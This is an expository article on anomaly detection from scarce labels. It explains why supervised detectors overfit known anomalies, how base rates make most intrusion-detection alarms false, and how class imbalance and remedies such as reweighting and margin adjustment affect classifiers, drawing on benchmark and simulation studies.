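# Anomaly detection from scarce labels: why supervised detectors overfit known anomalies, and what is gained by learning normal behaviour

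## What an anomaly detector is and what it can be trained on

Anomaly detection is the task of finding data that depart from normal behaviour. Banks use it to notice stolen credit cards, engineers to find faults in spacecraft, and network operators to catch break-ins. Statisticians were already studying outlying observations in the nineteenth century, according to *Anomaly Detection* (2009), a widely used survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar.

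In computer security, the main alternative is signature detection, in which experts define in advance what an attack looks like and software searches for matches. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains that signatures catch known attacks efficiently but struggle with unknown ones, whereas a system that flags unusual activity might catch an attack nobody has described yet. Such a system can still be wrong, because unusual and malicious are different properties. A backup job moved from midnight to noon is unusual but harmless, while an intruder who logs in with a stolen password during office hours can look ordinary. Chandola and colleagues point out that attackers also deliberately adapt to make their actions appear normal.

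### A monitor that scores flows

A monitor on an organisation's network is one example of an anomaly detector. Software summarises each connection as a flow, a list of numbers such as the connection's duration and the counts and sizes of its packets. From these numbers, and without reading any messages, the monitor computes a single anomaly score, which is higher for stranger flows. The operator chooses a threshold, and any flow that scores above it raises an alarm.

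Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, built several monitors of this sort from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of labelled network traffic recorded over five days. Zaro removed addresses, port numbers and timestamps, which can reveal a flow's label, leaving 82 usable numbers per flow. Zaro set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for 20,000 benign (normal) flows kept out of training, so that 1% of those flows scored above it.

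That 1% is a target for the false-positive rate, the share of normal examples that raise an alarm. The detection rate is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm at the same threshold. With s(x) for the score of a flow x and τ for the threshold:

- false-positive rate = P( s(x) > τ, given that x is normal )
- detection rate = P( s(x) > τ, given that x is an anomaly )

Lowering the threshold τ raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) therefore defines the goal as the highest detection rate available under a cap on the false-positive rate. In practice, operators first fit the score to training data and then set the threshold using a separate sample. The second step needs only normal examples, so an operator who has never recorded an attack can still choose a false-positive rate but cannot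 measure the detection rate this way.

The chosen false-positive rate holds only while normal traffic stays the same. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each kind of flow and tested on the latest 30%, thresholds set for a 1% rate produced false alarms on 1.4% to 1.6% of benign flows, even within five days of recording.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Axelsson notes that the curve has the same two ends for any detector, because both rates are 100% when it alarms on everything and zero when it alarms on nothing. Random guessing gives the straight line between them. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires no choice of threshold, which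 makes it convenient for comparing methods but also means it can overstate how well a monitor performs at the one threshold it has to use.

What a detector's score measures depends on how the detector computes it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of normal behaviour as a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), and of an anomaly as any x whose density falls below some level. A natural score is then −log p⁺(x), which is large wherever normal data are rare. Nobody knows p⁺ for network traffic, so a detector has to estimate it, or at least estimate where its dense region ends. Zaro's main monitors were instead classifiers, whose scores rose with a flow's resemblance to the attacks in the training set. A flow unlike anything on record is sure to score high under the true −log p⁺(x), but not necessarily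 under a classifier.

### What the training data contain

Suppose first that investigators have labelled every flow in the recorded traffic as benign or as part of an attack. A classifier trained on both kinds of flow is a supervised detector. Ruff and colleagues observe that if the labelled attacks were representative of all future attacks, this would be ordinary two-class classification and hardly an anomaly detection problem. Labelled attacks are rarely representative, because "anomaly" covers everything that is not normal, and no collection of examples can represent all of that.

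More often the operator has plenty of ordinary traffic and no labelled attacks, which Chandola and colleagues describe as typical of intrusion detection. A normal-only detector (many papers say "one-class") builds a description of normal data and scores each new flow by how far it departs from that description. The training data is usually assumed to be purely normal, because nobody inspects a million flows to check. Ruff and colleagues therefore model the realistic case as a mixture of normal data and anomalies in proportions 1 − η and η, where η is the contamination rate. At η = 0.0001, a million training flows contain about 100 from attacks. As η grows, the estimated boundary of normality expands to include more attacks, and a patient attacker can expand it deliberately.

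Some operators fall between these cases. They have a lot of mostly normal traffic and a few confirmed attacks, perhaps found by following up earlier alarms. From here on, "semi-supervised detector" means one trained on normal or mostly normal data plus a few labelled anomalies. It still mainly learns to describe normal data, and the labelled anomalies provide extra information about what that description should exclude.

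"Semi-supervised" needs a fixed meaning because the literature uses it both for training on normal data alone and for adding a few labelled anomalies. Chandola and colleagues used it in the first sense. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) follows them and calls adding incomplete anomaly labels "weakly supervised". Ruff and colleagues find the older usage "confusing terminology" and reserve the word for data that include labelled anomalies, as does *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025). Ye and colleagues knew both conventions and returned to the older one.

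| Source | Normal data only | Normal data plus a few labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Chandola and colleagues | semi-supervised | supervised |
| Pang and colleagues | semi-supervised | weakly supervised |
| Ruff and colleagues | unsupervised | semi-supervised |
| Ye and colleagues | semi-supervised | supervised |
| *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* | unsupervised | semi-supervised |
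| Usage here | normal-only | semi-supervised |

The term "unsupervised" is also unreliable. Chandola and colleagues use it for methods that have no separate training data and assume that anomalies are rare in the data being searched. Anyone comparing results across papers has to look at what data went into training and ignore the name.

### Self-supervision is about features

Unlike the other terms on the list, "self-supervised" describes the task a network is trained on. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) describes it as training a network on a proxy task, often unrelated to the final one, whose answers come from the data themselves, so nobody has to label anything. With photographs, the network might restore the colours of a grey copy or work out how far a picture has been rotated. With flows, it might fill in a missing packet count from the other numbers.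 The trained network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a detector can use in place of the raw data.

Hojjati and colleagues classify self-supervised methods as unsupervised learning. That fits methods that use no labels at any stage, but self-supervised pretraining does not restrict how the detector is trained afterwards. Pang and colleagues describe a class of detectors in which feature extraction and anomaly scoring are independent steps. The same pretrained network could therefore feed a supervised, a normal-only or a semi-supervised detector. In *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and use its weights to initialise both a normal-only detector and a version that adds labelled anomalies. The second detector combines self-supervised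 pretraining with semi-supervised use of labels.

### New examples and new kinds

A detector overfits when it does well on its training data but worse on new data, and a larger gap means more overfitting. The usual check is to hold back a random part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and test on the part held back.

New data, though, may contain either new examples of a known attack type or a type that was absent from the training data. For example, a monitor trained only on port scans (probes for open services) may meet another port scan, or it may meet a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under remote control. Zaro measured both situations for a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, with the threshold set for 1% false positives. The forest detected practically 100% of new flows from the six attack families in its training data. Zaro then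 removed one family at a time, retrained the forest, and tested it on the missing family. The average detection rate over the six families was 76%.

By the ordinary check, this forest hardly overfits. The check is somewhat generous, since flows from one attack session are nearly identical and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets, but splitting by time only lowered detection of known families to 99.5%. Neither figure would lead a reader to expect the 76%. "Overfitting to known anomalies" is therefore broader than the textbook sense of overfitting, because a detector can pass every test on new examples of known kinds and still miss new kinds. Papers on intrusion detection often call an attack of a kind absent from training "zero-day", but "unseen attack" is a plainer name.

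Signature systems share this problem with trained classifiers. Axelsson reports that when Lincoln Laboratory evaluated signature systems for DARPA, the American military research agency, their detection rates fell sharply on unknown attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Whether a 76% detection rate on unseen attacks is good enough depends on how many false alarms come with it, and that depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 belong to attacks, and its monitor has Zaro's 76% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate.

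| | Attack flows | Benign flows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 76 | 9,999 | 10,075 |
| No alarm | 24 | 989,901 | 989,925 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About 10,000 alarms are false and 76 are real, so an analyst who opens one at random has a 0.75% chance of finding an attack. In general, with π for the share of flows that are attacks, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

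share of alarms that are real = πD / ( πD + (1 − π)F ).

With π at 0.0001, the term containing F is much larger than the other. Even with perfect detection, only 100 of 10,099 alarms would be real, which is still under 1%. For half the alarms to be real at 76% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 13,000, and raising the threshold that far would normally lower the detection rate too. The absence of an alarm adds little information, because 99.99% of all flows are benign and the share among flows that raise no alarm is only slightly higher, at 99.998%.

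Axelsson brought this argument to intrusion detection, first in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The fallacy is ignoring how common a condition is when judging a test for it. For example, if 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied this to a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Treating ten records as one event, Axelsson found that with a perfect detection rate, two-thirds of alarms would be real if the false-positive rate were 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be if it were 1 in 1,000. On this reasoning, a detector is limited more by how well it avoids false alarms on benign activity than by how well it recognises intrusions. Networks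 have since grown, and *BARS* (2026) gives the example of 10 million benign flows a day, where a 1% false-positive rate produces about 100,000 false alerts.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the numbers used to reach it. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption and that it is also difficult to choose what to count. A port scan can spread over many flows, and an operator may need only one alarm to notice it, so detecting 76% of attack flows is not the same as detecting 76% of attacks. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that the arithmetic does not set one acceptable false-positive rate for every site.

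Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois collected between 2018 and 2022. Its analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matched the activity it was written for but the activity had a legitimate reason. The percentages do not carry over to a trained detector, because the alerts came from predefined rules at one centre with an unusually open network. They do show that "false alarm" covers several things, some of which no improvement in the anomaly score would remove. Despite this volume, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in those years could not be detected from the network alerts.

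## Why a handful of labelled anomalies is too few

A classifier trained on five labelled anomalies can miss most new ones, even when they come from the same source as the first five. With so few examples, many rules separate the anomalies from normal data, and most of those rules depend on which five examples happened to be in the training set.

### Rules that fit by coincidence

Suppose an investigator has confirmed 5 attack flows and describes every flow by 80 yes/no features that have nothing to do with attacks, such as whether the source port is an even number. Each feature is "yes" for half of all flows, whether attack or benign, independently of the other features. The five attacks agree on a feature if all are "yes" or all are "no", which has probability

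2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16.

About 5 of the 80 features will therefore take a single value across every recorded attack. A classifier can combine these into a rule that raises an alarm when a flow has all five values. The rule catches every training attack and fires on only (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 of benign flows, about 3%, so it looks like a good detector on the training data. But a new attack also matches each value only half the time, so the rule catches just 1/32 of new attacks, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

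With m such features and n anomalies, the expected number of coincidences is m × 2^(1−n), so each additional anomaly halves it. For 80 features, it is 5 with 5 anomalies, about 0.16 with 10 and about 0.00015 with 20. The number of anomalies needed grows slowly with the number of features. Bringing the expected number of coincidences below one takes 8 anomalies for 80 features and 18 for 80,000. Numerical features such as duration produce more coincidences than this formula predicts, because the threshold that splits them is also fitted during training.

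Even a feature that really does indicate attacks may not prevent overfitting. Suppose one feature is present in every attack and in 10% of benign flows. Used alone, it catches every attack with a 10% false-positive rate. Adding one of the coincidental features lowers the false-positive rate to 5% and still catches every training attack, so a training procedure that rewards fit will favour the addition. But the added feature also cuts the detection rate on new attacks from 100% to 50%. Adding all five leaves a false-positive rate of 0.3% and a detection rate of 3%.

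Only more examples of attacks can expose the mistake, because it comes from coincidences among the five attacks. Another million benign flows would just show, correctly, that the rule seldom fires on benign traffic.

### Fourteen detectors on simulated faults

With real data, we rarely know how well the best possible detector would do, so it is hard to tell a poor detector from a hard problem. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* by generating their own data. The healthy examples form three clusters in a line, and the faults form about 200 small clusters arranged in a ring around the middle one. They made one version with 2 features and another with 10, in which the ring becomes a hypersphere.

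Since they knew both distributions, they could compute an ideal anomaly score, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio (how probable an example is among faults, divided by how probable it is among healthy examples):

g(x) = log p_fault(x) − log p_healthy(x).

This ideal detector has an AUROC of 0.99 in both versions. It is still imperfect because some faults look just like healthy examples. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detects about 93% of faults in the 2-feature version and 85% in the 10-feature version.

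Wheat and colleagues compared the ideal detector with 14 real ones. Four were supervised, four were semi-supervised, and six were normal-only, with all faults removed from their training data. In the main runs, 0.5% of training examples were faulty, so training sets of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples held about 5, 10, 25 and 50 faults. For each size, they simulated at least 199 training sets, then tested the detectors on 40,960 new examples from the same distributions, half of them faulty. The ranges below cover the middle 95% of AUROC results for the ideal detector and five of the others.

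| Detector | 2 features, 5 faults | 2 features, 50 faults | 10 features, 5 faults | 10 features, 50 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.989–0.991 | 0.989–0.991 | 0.990–0.991 | 0.990–0.991 |
| Nearest neighbours (normal-only) | 0.974–0.984 | 0.981–0.985 | 0.954–0.975 | 0.969–0.974 |
| Deep SVDD (normal-only) | 0.348–0.473 | 0.447–0.463 | 0.397–0.508 | 0.467–0.502 |
| XGBOD (semi-supervised) | 0.953–0.982 | 0.968–0.985 | 0.870–0.963 | 0.967–0.981 |
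| SVM (supervised) | 0.155–0.948 | 0.976–0.987 | 0.355–0.922 | 0.948–0.975 |
| XGBoost (supervised) | 0.512–0.869 | 0.962–0.979 | 0.477–0.744 | 0.923–0.950 |

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. With 5 faults and 2 features, its AUROC ranged from 0.155 to 0.948 depending on the training set. At 0.155, it scored most faults as less strange than most healthy examples. An operator has only one training set and cannot tell from it whether the detector will perform well or badly. With 50 faults, the SVM had the best average rank of all 14 detectors in the 2-feature version.

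Every feature in this simulation is useful, so the coincidence is in where the labelled faults lie. Five faults can come from at most five of the 200 small clusters, and little in the training data leads a classifier to extend its alarm region around the rest of the ring. A nearest-neighbour detector flags anything far from healthy data in any direction. The simulation favours this detector because the faults surround the normal data, and classifiers would do better on a fault type confined to one corner.

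Training only on normal data is not enough, however. Deep SVDD is a neural network that maps normal data into a small ball and scores examples by their distance from the ball's centre. Wheat and colleagues ran it with default settings, and it performed at or below chance throughout.

A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at a fixed threshold. With 50 faults and 10 features, the SVM's AUROC was 0.948 to 0.975, close to the ideal detector's 0.99. But at a threshold set for 1% false positives, the SVM caught between 48% and 70% of faults, while the ideal detector caught 83% to 86%. When nearest neighbours was trained on the smallest sets, its false-positive rates ranged up to 100%. In a few simulations, it raised an alarm on every healthy example despite ranking them well. With 2,000 examples, the top of that range fell below 3%.

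### The number of faults mattered more than the amount of data

In the main runs, the number of faults and the number of healthy examples grew together. To separate their effects, Wheat and colleagues varied the share of faults from 0.05% to 20% and compared the best detector of each kind. Normal-only detectors led in every combination with 20 or fewer faults. In the 2-feature version, supervised detectors led consistently from 40 faults when the training set had 1,000 or 5,000 examples, and from 50 when it had 10,000. In the 10-feature version, semi-supervised detectors led from 40 faults at every training-set size. The most successful of these, XGBOD, runs several label-free detectors and adds their scores to the features used by XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees.

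The detectors that used labels overtook the normal-only ones because they improved steeply, while the normal-only ones stayed about the same. For a fixed number of faults, adding healthy examples rarely made a statistically significant difference. The same kind of detector performed better whether the twenty faults were among 1,000 examples or 10,000, although the larger set is ten times more imbalanced. The ratio between the classes has other effects, but it does not explain this failure.

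Wheat and colleagues report that detectors trained with labels need 30 to 50 faults to catch up with those trained without them, but this figure comes from comparing the highest-scoring detector of each kind in their simulation. An operator has to choose a detector before the test data can show which one scores highest.

### Validation fails for the same reason

The usual way to choose is cross-validation. Wheat and colleagues split each training set into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this for each part before averaging the five results. With five faults, each part contains one, so the AUROC for that part is the share of about 200 healthy examples that a single fault outscores.

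The ideal detector needs no training, so the gap between its validation and test scores comes from measurement error alone. With 5 faults and 2 features, its test AUROC ranged from 0.011 below its validation score to 0.047 above. The SVM's ranged from 0.547 below to 0.218 above. Much of this extra error arises because the classifier that is deployed is not one of those that were validated. Cross-validation scores five classifiers, each trained on four faults, and the operator then deploys a sixth, trained on all five. When one fault can move the boundary a long way, the first five scores are poor evidence of how well the sixth classifier will perform. With 50 faults, the SVM's range narrowed to between 0.014 below and 0.022 above.

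Detection rates are even harder to estimate. A detector that catches all five held-out anomalies might have a true detection rate of only 55%, because a detector with that rate would still catch all five about 1 time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the same 1-in-20 standard, catching 20 out of 20 would raise the lower limit on the true rate to 86%, and catching 50 out of 50 would raise it to 94%. Wheat and colleagues likewise found that validation results predicted the share of missed faults much less reliably than they predicted AUROC.

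Choosing the detector with the best validation score makes the problem worse because, as with the 80 features, one of many detectors can score well by chance. Suppose 14 detectors each catch half of all anomalies, independently. The chance that at least one catches all five anomalies in validation is 1 − (31/32)¹⁴, or 36%, and the operator would then pick a detector that misses half of all anomalies.

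In the simulation with 5 faults and 2 features, the test AUROC of the detector chosen by validation ranged from 0.476 below its validation AUROC to 0.016 above it. For nearest neighbours chosen in advance, the range was 0.026 below to 0.067 above. Validation selected XGBOD most often, in 28% of simulations, but XGBOD was not among the five detectors that most often did best on the test data. Wheat and colleagues suspect that validation is most likely to wrongly select methods with many parameters.

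The same scores must also be used to choose a detector's settings. The SVM had 54 possible combinations, and a bad choice may explain some of the spread in its results. It cannot explain all of the spread, because XGBoost had no settings to tune and its results still ranged from 0.512 to 0.869. On this evidence, an operator with five labelled anomalies is safer choosing a simple normal-only detector in advance than comparing 14 candidates and picking the best.

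### How many labels real datasets require

A simulation with one shape of fault cannot establish a general number. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the first large check, tested 30 detectors on 57 mostly tabular datasets and revealed the labels of only some training anomalies. With 1% of the anomalies labelled, the median AUROC was 0.61 for supervised detectors and 0.76 for semi-supervised ones. With 5% labelled, the medians were 0.73 and 0.81. Most supervised detectors needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to beat the best unsupervised detector, whereas most semi-supervised ones needed only 1%.

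Those percentages amount to very few labels. According to the *Supplementary Material for ADBench*, Han and colleagues cut large datasets to 10,000 rows, and the median share of anomalies was 5%. They trained on 70% of the rows, so a dataset with 10,000 rows and 5% anomalies has 350 training anomalies. Labelling 10% of these gives 35 labels, which is consistent with the 30 to 50 faults in the simulation, and labelling 1% gives 3 or 4.

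Semi-supervised detectors could win with 3 or 4 labels, which does not fit the simulation, but the training data differed. Han and colleagues' label-free detectors had to learn from data that still contained all the anomalies, whereas Wheat and colleagues had removed the faults. When Han and colleagues increased this contamination by repeating each anomaly six times, the median change in AUROC was a 16% fall for label-free detectors, while detectors with labels barely changed. The supervised detectors' low scores reflect mislabelled training data as well as the small sample. With 1% of anomalies labelled, a classifier that treats unlabelled rows as normal learns from 99 mislabelled anomalies for every correct one.

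In another experiment relevant to the coincidence explanation, Han and colleagues labelled every anomaly and then added irrelevant features, up to half as many as the original features. Even the worst supervised detector lost no more than about 5% of its AUROC, while label-free and semi-supervised detectors lost up to 10%. With plenty of labels, then, a classifier is good at discarding irrelevant features, whereas a normal-only detector has no labels it can use to identify them.

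The other experiment used artificial anomalies of known types. A few labels were enough to beat the best label-free detector when the anomalies formed tight clusters, but most detectors that used labels did worse than the label-free one when the anomalies were scattered. A detector can therefore learn more from five examples of a repetitive attack than from fifty of a varied one.

Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, fixed the number of labelled anomalies as well as the percentage. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are real against the detection rate. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of anomalies in the data. These are their averages over 47 tables:

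| Detector | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (supervised) | 0.457 | 0.635 | 0.689 | 0.809 |
| XGBOD (semi-supervised) | 0.385 | 0.580 | 0.657 | 0.791 |
| DevNet (semi-supervised) | 0.517 | 0.610 | 0.648 | 0.697 |
| TabPFN (pretrained on other tables) | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.735 | 0.842 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained on other tables) | 0.482 | 0.710 | 0.761 | 0.859 |

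The median label-free detector scored 0.365, so by this measure even one label beats none. The median is an easy standard to beat, though, and Wheat and colleagues compared against the best normal-only detector instead. Even so, XGBoost scored only 0.241 with 1% of anomalies labelled. On image data, the median label-free detector scored 0.360. TabPFN scored below that with one label and well above it with five, while Deep SAD, the semi-supervised detector of Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, needed ten labels to exceed it.

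Across the results table, detectors with only five labels still had much room to improve. CatBoost, another classifier made of decision trees, gained 0.17 between 5 and 50 labels. TabPFN and TabICLv2, which scored highest from five labels upwards, are tabular foundation models: networks pretrained on many other tables that use the labelled rows as context and predict the rest without further training. Pretraining may help them recognise which patterns in a table are likely to be real, so that five anomalies no longer have to supply all the evidence. Even so, both gained at least 0.15 between 5 and 50 labels.

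Yao and colleagues also qualify the finding that extra normal data help little. Adding unlabelled rows had almost no effect with one labelled anomaly, but with 50 labelled anomalies, increasing the unlabelled rows to 1,000 raised some detectors' scores by more than 0.40. Wheat and colleagues began at about 1,000 examples, so the two results could both be right if a detector needs a fair amount of normal data and, beyond that, the labelled anomalies limit its performance.

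### Counting attacks instead of rows

All these thresholds assume that each labelled anomaly is a separate piece of evidence. In recorded data, one incident often produces many anomalous rows. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted unbroken anomalous episodes. In one subset of PSM, a dataset with 25 channels of measurements over time, the training data contained nearly 1,200 anomalous time steps but only 12 episodes. A small supervised network trained on this data reached an AUROC of 0.68 on later data, below the 0.73 of principal component analysis, a classical method that used no labels. With 23 episodes, the network reached 0.80 and principal component analysis 0.74.

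Results on WADI, another of their datasets, suggest that fewer labelled anomalies can be enough. The training half had only 7 episodes, yet a supervised ensemble of decision trees scored 0.95, against 0.87 for a convolutional network trained on normal data. The small supervised network, trained on the same 7 episodes, scored 0.73. These scores are also based on few anomalies, since the test half had only 6 episodes.

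For a network operator, the equivalent of an episode is an attack session. The flows in one session are nearly identical, so for a port scan of a thousand flows, n in the coincidence formula is much closer to 1 than to 1,000.

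## What class imbalance does to a classifier, and what rebalancing repairs

Attacks are rare, so the recorded traffic used to train a classifier usually contains far more normal examples than anomalies. This class imbalance can misplace the classifier's threshold without affecting its scores, or it can distort the scores. An operator can move the threshold after training, but this won't help if the scores rank the examples badly.

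### A threshold in the wrong place

Suppose a monitor takes one measurement x of each flow. In benign traffic x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). In attacks it follows N(2,1), and there are 99 benign flows for every attack. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible raises an alarm only where an attack is the likelier explanation. The likelihood ratio between the two curves is e^(2x−2), so the condition is

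e^(2x−2) > 99, or x > 1 + ln(99)/2 ≈ 3.3.

If attacks and benign flows were equally common, the 99 would become 1 and the threshold would fall to 1. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) states that when two classes have bell curves of the same shape, in any number of measurements, imbalance shifts the ideal cut-off by the logarithm of the class ratio and changes nothing else.

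| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Errors in 10,000 flows | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (fewest errors) | 10% | 0.05% | 95 | 0.92 |
| 2.3 (1% false positives) | 37% | 1% | 162 | 0.92 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 84% | 16% | 1,587 | 0.92 |

The classifier with the fewest errors misses 90% of attacks and is barely more accurate than a monitor that never raises an alarm, which would make 100 errors. On real data, a trained classifier can even be less accurate than such a monitor. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography dataset on which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while calling every case normal gave 97.68%.

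The AUROC is the same in all three rows because the score is always x and only the threshold differs. Reweighting multiplies the training loss on each attack by some factor. Here, a factor of 99 would move the classifier from the first row to the last, as would changing the threshold by hand. An operator who sets the threshold for 1% false positives gets the middle row with or without reweighting.

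Rebalancing also makes a classifier overestimate the chance of an attack. At x = 1, a classifier trained with equal weights gives a 50% chance of an attack, but the true chance in this traffic is 1%. Intharah and colleagues report that independent studies of resampling found damaged calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match actual frequencies.

### Noise from the majority class

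In that example the classifier used the exact curves for both classes. Imbalance can do more harm to a classifier that has to learn from training examples, especially if it has more parameters than examples and can therefore fit all of them perfectly.

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analysed a simple case. Each example has a very large number of features and equals its class's mean plus random noise. The classifier is linear. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Training reduces the usual cross-entropy loss practically to zero. Earlier work had shown that this leads to the maximum-margin classifier, which is also what a support vector machine finds.

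With so many features, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other. Fitting one example therefore does little to fit the next, and the classifier has to fit each separately. All the training examples end up with practically equal influence. For two classes and no constant offset, the difference between the anomaly score and the normal score is proportional to

(sum of training anomalies − sum of training normal examples) · x.

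The dot is a dot product, which measures similarity, so an input scores high if its total similarity to the anomalies exceeds its total similarity to the normal examples. Let n_A and n_N be the numbers of anomalies and normal examples. A new anomaly shares its mean with the n_A training anomalies, and this shared part is the signal. But all n_A + n_N examples contribute noise, which grows with the square root of their number. The share of new anomalies that the classifier misses is then

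Q( a · n_A / √(n_A + n_N) ),

where a is the strength of the signal and Q(t) is the probability that an N(0,1) variable exceeds t.

With a = 1 and five anomalies, the classifier misses 5.7% of new anomalies if it trains on five normal examples and 41% if it trains on 500. As normal examples accumulate, the miss rate approaches 50%, which is chance, because the weights meant to recognise anomalies consist mostly of noise from normal examples.

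Whether a new threshold would help depends on the mean of the normal data. If that mean is distinctive, 500 examples estimate it well. New normal flows then score far below new anomalies, and a lower threshold separates the two almost perfectly. If the mean is zero, the normal examples contribute only noise, which makes the ranking worse. The same calculation then gives an AUROC of 0.87 with five normal examples and 0.56 with 500.

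Most classifiers also learn an offset, a constant added to the score. An unrestricted offset fixes the noise problem, because training then effectively compares the average anomaly with the average normal example, and the average of 500 normal examples is less noisy than the average of five. But the learned offset is badly wrong. Each training anomaly makes up a fifth of the anomaly average, so it resembles that average more than a new anomaly does. In units where an example's noise has length 1, training anomalies score about 0.2 and training normal examples about 0, so the boundary falls near 0.1. New examples of both classes score close to 0, on the normal side of the boundary. Mor and Carmon find that, as the number of features grows without limit, the classifier misses every new example of the rarer class.

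Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, describe the same distortion in support vector machines and logistic regression. The scores of each class form a bell curve on new data, but on training data the scores that would fall short of the margin pile up at the margin instead. In their simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a 15% minority, more than half of the minority's scores piled up there. They saw the same pattern in gene-activity data, photographs and film reviews. A threshold chosen from training scores will therefore be wrong. Choosing it from normal flows kept out of training, as in Zaro's monitors, avoids the problem.

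### Why reweighting fades

Reweighting is meant to correct for class imbalance by making each missed anomaly count for more in the loss, where it would otherwise be one error among thousands of examples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected deep networks early in training, but that the effect shrank as training went on if the network could separate the training classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained this formally.

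The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. Once the classifier gets an example right by a margin m (the gap between the correct class's score and the other), the loss on that example is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by 100 gives

100 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 4.6)),

so a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. While margins are around 5, that is a large change. But a classifier that can separate its training data keeps lowering the loss by making all its scores larger, and when margins reach 1,000, a shift of 4.6 hardly matters. The classifier ends up in the same place as without weights.

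This argument holds only for long training and a loss that falls exponentially with the margin. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting, as did batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that weights keep their influence if the loss falls as a power of the margin. With a loss of 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, however large the margin is. Weights also still matter in a small model that cannot fit all its training data, because the loss never reaches zero.

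### Logit adjustment and margin adjustment

Mor and Carmon analyse two remedies that still work when a classifier is trained to zero loss. The score, or logit, of class i is z_i, and the number of training examples in that class is n_i.

Logit adjustment leaves training alone and corrects the scores afterwards. The classifier picks the class with the largest

z_i − ι_i,

where the correction ι_i is larger for common classes. The standard choice is a tunable multiple of log n_i. With 500 normal examples and five anomalies, a multiple of one lowers the normal score by 4.6 relative to the anomaly score. Mor and Carmon's theory instead recommends a correction proportional to n_i when the classifier learns an offset and has very many features. With only two classes, either version just moves the threshold, so the AUROC cannot change.

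Margin adjustment changes the training loss. For an example whose true class is y, ordinary cross-entropy is log Σ_i exp(z_i − z_y). The adjusted loss is

log Σ_i exp( (z_i − z_y) / δ_y ),

with a larger δ for rarer classes, usually δ_y = n_y^(−γ) for a tunable γ. Reducing this loss to zero makes the margins of different classes proportional to their δ. At γ = 1, the five anomalies get a margin 100 times that of the 500 normal examples. Unlike the shift of 4.6, this ratio does not fade as scores grow.

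In the model without an offset, margin adjustment multiplies each class's sum of examples by that class's δ. When γ = 1, the sums become averages, so the 500 normal examples no longer outweigh the five anomalies.

| Classifier without an offset, signal strength 1 | 5 anomalies, 5 normal | 5 anomalies, 500 normal | 5 and 500, margin-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New anomalies missed at a threshold of zero | 5.7% | 41% | 1.3% |
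| AUROC if normal data are centred on zero | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

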